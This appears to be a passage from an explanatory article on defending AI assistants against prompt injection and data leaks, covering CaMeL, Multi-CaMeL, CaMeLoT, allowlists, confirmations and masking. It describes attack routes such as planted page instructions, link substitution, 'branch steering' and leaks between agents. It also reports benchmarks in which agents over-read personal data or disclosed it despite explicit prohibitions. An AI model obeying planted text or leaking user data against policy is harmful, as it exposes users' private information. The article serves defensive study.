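This reduced the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of instructions planted in text, but only from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The models were small and had no safety training, so the effect on a commercial assistant could be different. The software must also identify which text is data. This is easy for a fetched web page but harder for a document the user has pasted into a message.

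### A model that reads but cannot act

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and plans the actions, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. If the quarantined model follows the instructions on the hay fever page, the only result is a bad summary.

This split doesn't protect the values that a planned action uses. If the user asks the assistant to email the clinic named on a page, the page's owner can supply a false address, and the assistant will send the email there without departing from its plan.

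Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), adds protection for such values. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call based on the tool, the values and their labels.

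### The pharmacy request step by step

The table shows a plan that CaMeL might produce for the pharmacy request, with suitable labels.

| Step | Result | Sources | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the location from the phone | The user's location | Phone | User, maps service |
| 2. Send it to the maps service to find pharmacies | A list of pharmacies | Phone, maps service | User, maps service |
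| 3. Open the page the user named | The page's text | Website (untrusted) | Anyone |
| 4. Have the quarantined model summarise the text | A summary | Website (untrusted) | Anyone |
| 5. Show the list and the summary | The answer | All of the above | User |

The interpreter labels the location in step 1, and only the maps search in step 2 may send it to an outside service. The planted instructions reach a model in step 4, but that model can't open web addresses. The plan was complete before that step, so it contains no request to the attacker's site.

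The labels become important when the plan has to use something from the page. Suppose the user also asks the assistant to try the pharmacy finder that the page links to. The plan now includes a step in which the quarantined model extracts the link, and another that opens it with the location attached. The page's owner can substitute a link to their own server. To prevent this, a policy can allow a request to destination $d$ only if

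$$d \in \bigcap_i \text{Readers}(a_i),$$

where $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ are the values in the request. Every value must therefore permit that destination. The location permits only the user and the maps service, so the interpreter blocks the request to the attacker's server. It also blocks a request to a genuine pharmacy finder, unless the policy's author or the user has approved that site.

The labels would not have stopped the calendar attack on Gemini, because it revealed the phone's IP address without putting any location in the request. A question about tomorrow's meetings gives the assistant no reason to open a website, so a fixed plan would have prevented it from opening one while answering. However, the user's next message triggered the attack, and the assistant would make a new plan for that message. This protection would therefore have worked only if the software kept the event titles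 in the previous answer away from the planner.

### CaMeL's guarantee and its results

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the program takes, but it can't add a new branch.

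*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) mathematically proves a related guarantee for this kind of planner. It also points out that label checks are no use in an ordinary agent, where a single model reads everything. Anything the model writes after opening a web page may depend on that page, so a policy on sending email would block every message.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that the original CaMeL system completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to systems in which a main agent delegates work to specialised agents, as Gemini's does. The table shows how often 949 planted attacks succeeded against each model.

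| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for most of the average improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which Peters-Gill and colleagues say may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. They also ran CaMeL with no security policies, so the results show the effect of its fixed plans but not the effect of rules about who may receive a value.

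When CaMeL was applied to individual agents, every attack that succeeded exploited the boundary between agents. In a separate demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The main agent fetched the records, which contained planted text, and included a summary of them in its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole message as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The same could happen in the pharmacy example if the user asked the assistant to text the page summary to a friend.

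Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planner gets only the instructions, and the labels stay attached to the data.

The protection makes agents less useful. On a different benchmark of 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any, so developers have to document the exact format of every tool's output in advance.

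### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL may read the user's location and run several steps before a policy refuses the last one. Nikolaou and colleagues extend it with CaMeLoT, which checks the plan before the assistant uses any tool. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states and uses a model checker, a tool for formal verification, to test rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{location sent} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted}).$$

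$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every possible path". CaMeLoT ranks sources from trusted to untrusted, and a value made from several others takes the least trusted of their labels. Before the phone supplied the location, CaMeLoT would reject the plan to send it to a link from the hay fever page. It would also show the planner which path broke the rule, so the planner could try again with the maps service. But CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because it considers paths through loops that would never occur in practice.

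#### Agents that work through a screen

Planning in advance is much harder for agents that operate a screen, because what will appear on it is unpredictable. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write branches for many possible situations. The average plan had 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for AgentDojo tasks. Strong commercial models kept at most 57% of their normal performance.

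An attacker can still mislead the model that reads the screen. In an attack they call "branch steering", Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. Policies do little to prevent this, because the same kind of click could close a notice or, on a phone like the one that ran Doubao, start sharing a live location.

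### Limiting where data can go

An operator can restrict where data is sent without adopting a fixed plan. An allowlist names the services that may receive requests, and ordinary software blocks requests to all others. If only the maps service may receive the user's location, the wording of the attacker's planted instructions makes no difference. An allowlist would have blocked a request from Gemini's or Grok's browsing tool to an unlisted server.

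An assistant that browses the whole web can't work from a short allowlist of sites. A compromise is to let it open any site but apply the allowlist to requests containing private data. The software then has to track that data, because the model might rewrite or encode it.

An approved destination can still receive more personal data than it needs. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a user's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to prepare a product offer. A memo from an untrusted source stated that the offer service required these details. Depending on the model, 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions produced a tool call that included at least one of these details.

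Those rates include sessions with the weakest privacy policy. In the 90 sessions that explicitly prohibited sharing the details, the models shared them in 40 (44%). With the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek configurations never disclosed anything, while the three Claude configurations disclosed details in 8 of 18 sessions. Each model had only 24 sessions, and none involved location, but a home address would fit just as easily into an extra field of an otherwise valid request. Dong and colleagues recommend software that checks the purpose and destination of each field before the call goes out.

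### Asking the user

If a request isn't on the allowlist, the assistant can ask the user to approve it, naming the recipient and showing the actual values, as Adversa recommended for Grok. Tallam and Miller, who work for the security company SentinelAI, suggest asking only when the risk justifies it. Reading public data would need no confirmation, changes to the user's own files might need a quick one, and sending data to outsiders would need stronger approval. They warn that people who see too many confirmation requests approve them by reflex, though they don't measure how often. In the pharmacy example, the assistant could ask only about the pharmacy finder and use the maps service without asking, because the user has just requested a search that needs it.

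Showing the recipient also helps with mistakes that no attacker caused. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to act on a named person's record, such as a flight booking, when two records matched the name. When the search results showed one record and included the other only in the number of matches, 23 of 36 older agents acted on the visible one in more than half of their runs. When the results showed both, only six did.

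The newest Claude and GPT models never acted in either case, but they acted in at least 93% of runs when the search gave no sign of a second record. An assistant asked to share a live location with "Maria" could make the same mistake if its contact search returned only the first Maria. The user could catch the mistake if the confirmation showed that contact's surname and number.

### Collecting less

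An assistant can't leak a location it never received. For a list of nearby pharmacies, a coarse location is usually enough. One hundredth of a degree of latitude is about 1.1 km, so rounding both coordinates to two decimal places moves the position by at most

$$\sqrt{0.55^2 + 0.55^2} \approx 0.8 \text{ km}.$$

The maps service can return pharmacies around the rounded point, and the phone can sort them by true distance without sending its exact position. De Montjoye and colleagues showed that rounding protects a long series of locations much less than a single one.

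Agents that choose what data to read often collect more than they need. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks that required no out-of-scope personal data. The agents still read such data in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases, with no attacker involved. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to read more of it.

In one case, an agent that needed two laboratory results from a patient's record could request just those two fields or the full record, which included the patient's home address. Instructing the agent in the system prompt to show restraint reduced unnecessary reading, but only from 20.6% to 11.8% of cases for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest enforcing limits through the tools, for example by offering the agent only the fields the task requires. An assistant that needs a city for a weather forecast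 could then request the city without receiving the rest of the address.

#### Forms that ask for too much

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a website asks for information the user hasn't provided. A person might leave the field blank, but an agent often searches the user's account pages or files for the answer. While searching, it reads other private data, which it may then enter in the form's optional fields. Text on the form suggesting that extra information would be useful is enough to cause this, without any planted instructions.

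Unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37% across three agent frameworks. The paper's main measure combines how many kinds of private data an agent submits with how sensitive they are, so the 37% may not be the share of tasks with a leak. The agents also disclosed details of other people, such as family members and travelling companions.

When Cheong and colleagues told the agents which sources they could use, only 30% of tasks succeeded, and 77% of those still involved a disclosure. A check that removed unauthorised content from each field just before submission eliminated over 96% of the disclosures without further reducing task success. Such a check depends on defining in advance what the form legitimately requires. The researchers could do this for four test scenarios, but it would be harder for an unfamiliar website.

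### Masking addresses

Many phone agents send screenshots to a model in the cloud. Software on the phone can hide private details first, but an agent can't order a delivery to an address that the software has erased.

*PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) replaces each address with a placeholder that the model can use in its instructions. The phone keeps the real address and inserts it when carrying out the action. The model can also request one part of the address, such as the city, and the phone fills in only that part.

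On tasks that required a hidden phone number or address, an agent using PrivacyGuard's placeholders completed 17 of 30 runs with one model and 20 of 30 with another. With an earlier kind of placeholder, which recognised an address only when it appeared in exactly the same form, the agent completed 8 and 7. In a broader test of 138 Android tasks with four models, PrivacyGuard changed the success rate by between −3.6 and +2.2 percentage points compared with no masking, a difference of at most five tasks. Masking can therefore preserve most of an agent's usefulness, although many tasks that depend directly on the hidden value still fail.

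The privacy protection is also incomplete. Models that examined the masked uploads from five-turn sessions could still at least partly recover 12% to 22% of the private values, compared with 33% to 72% for the closest earlier system.

Cruder masking disrupts agents more. *PriMobiBench* (2026) reports that masking individual screen elements made agents' actions roughly 15% to 20% less consistent. Software can reduce this disruption by hiding only what the task doesn't need. About 25% of the private information in that benchmark was sensitive but irrelevant to the task, while about 20% was sensitive and relevant. In *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), agents did better when the software hid only non-essential details, but still worse than with full information, largely because the software misidentified what to hide.

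Text placeholders also miss private information in pictures, as *CAPED* (2026) points out. A map with a dot on it can reveal where someone is without showing an address.

Masking mainly protects the user from whoever runs the cloud model. An attacker who hijacks the agent could still get the address by making the agent send them a message containing the placeholder, which the phone could replace with the real address before sending. Yuan and Li leave other parts of the agent to decide which actions to allow, so placeholders also need a check on the recipient.

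### What still gets through

None of these controls ensures that the assistant's answers are true. The quarantined model may follow instructions on the hay fever page and write that the nearest pharmacy has closed, or that the user must enter their address on another site to check stock. The assistant has taken no forbidden action, and CaMeL lets the summary through because the user is allowed to read it. Tallam and Miller propose scanning answers for suspicious links and instructions, but this has the same weaknesses as other filters. Labelling the summary as the website's words would at least show the user where its claims came from.

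CaMeL also needs someone to write a policy for each tool, and Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Even a personal assistant needs different rules for different recipients. A taxi app needs a precise pick-up point, a weather service needs only a city, and a friend might need a live position for an hour but not for a week. Rules that are too strict block useful requests, but each exception gives an attacker another possible route.

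Tallam and Miller describe how a program can reveal a secret without sending it, through the number of times it repeats a step or the time it takes. In the pharmacy example, the user might ask which of the listed pharmacies is open. If the assistant visits each one's website, no request contains the user's location, but anyone who can see the list of sites can work out the neighbourhood. Labels can prevent this if they carry over from the location to the list of pharmacies and then to each web address, but a policy that enforced them strictly would also stop the assistant from checking the opening hours.
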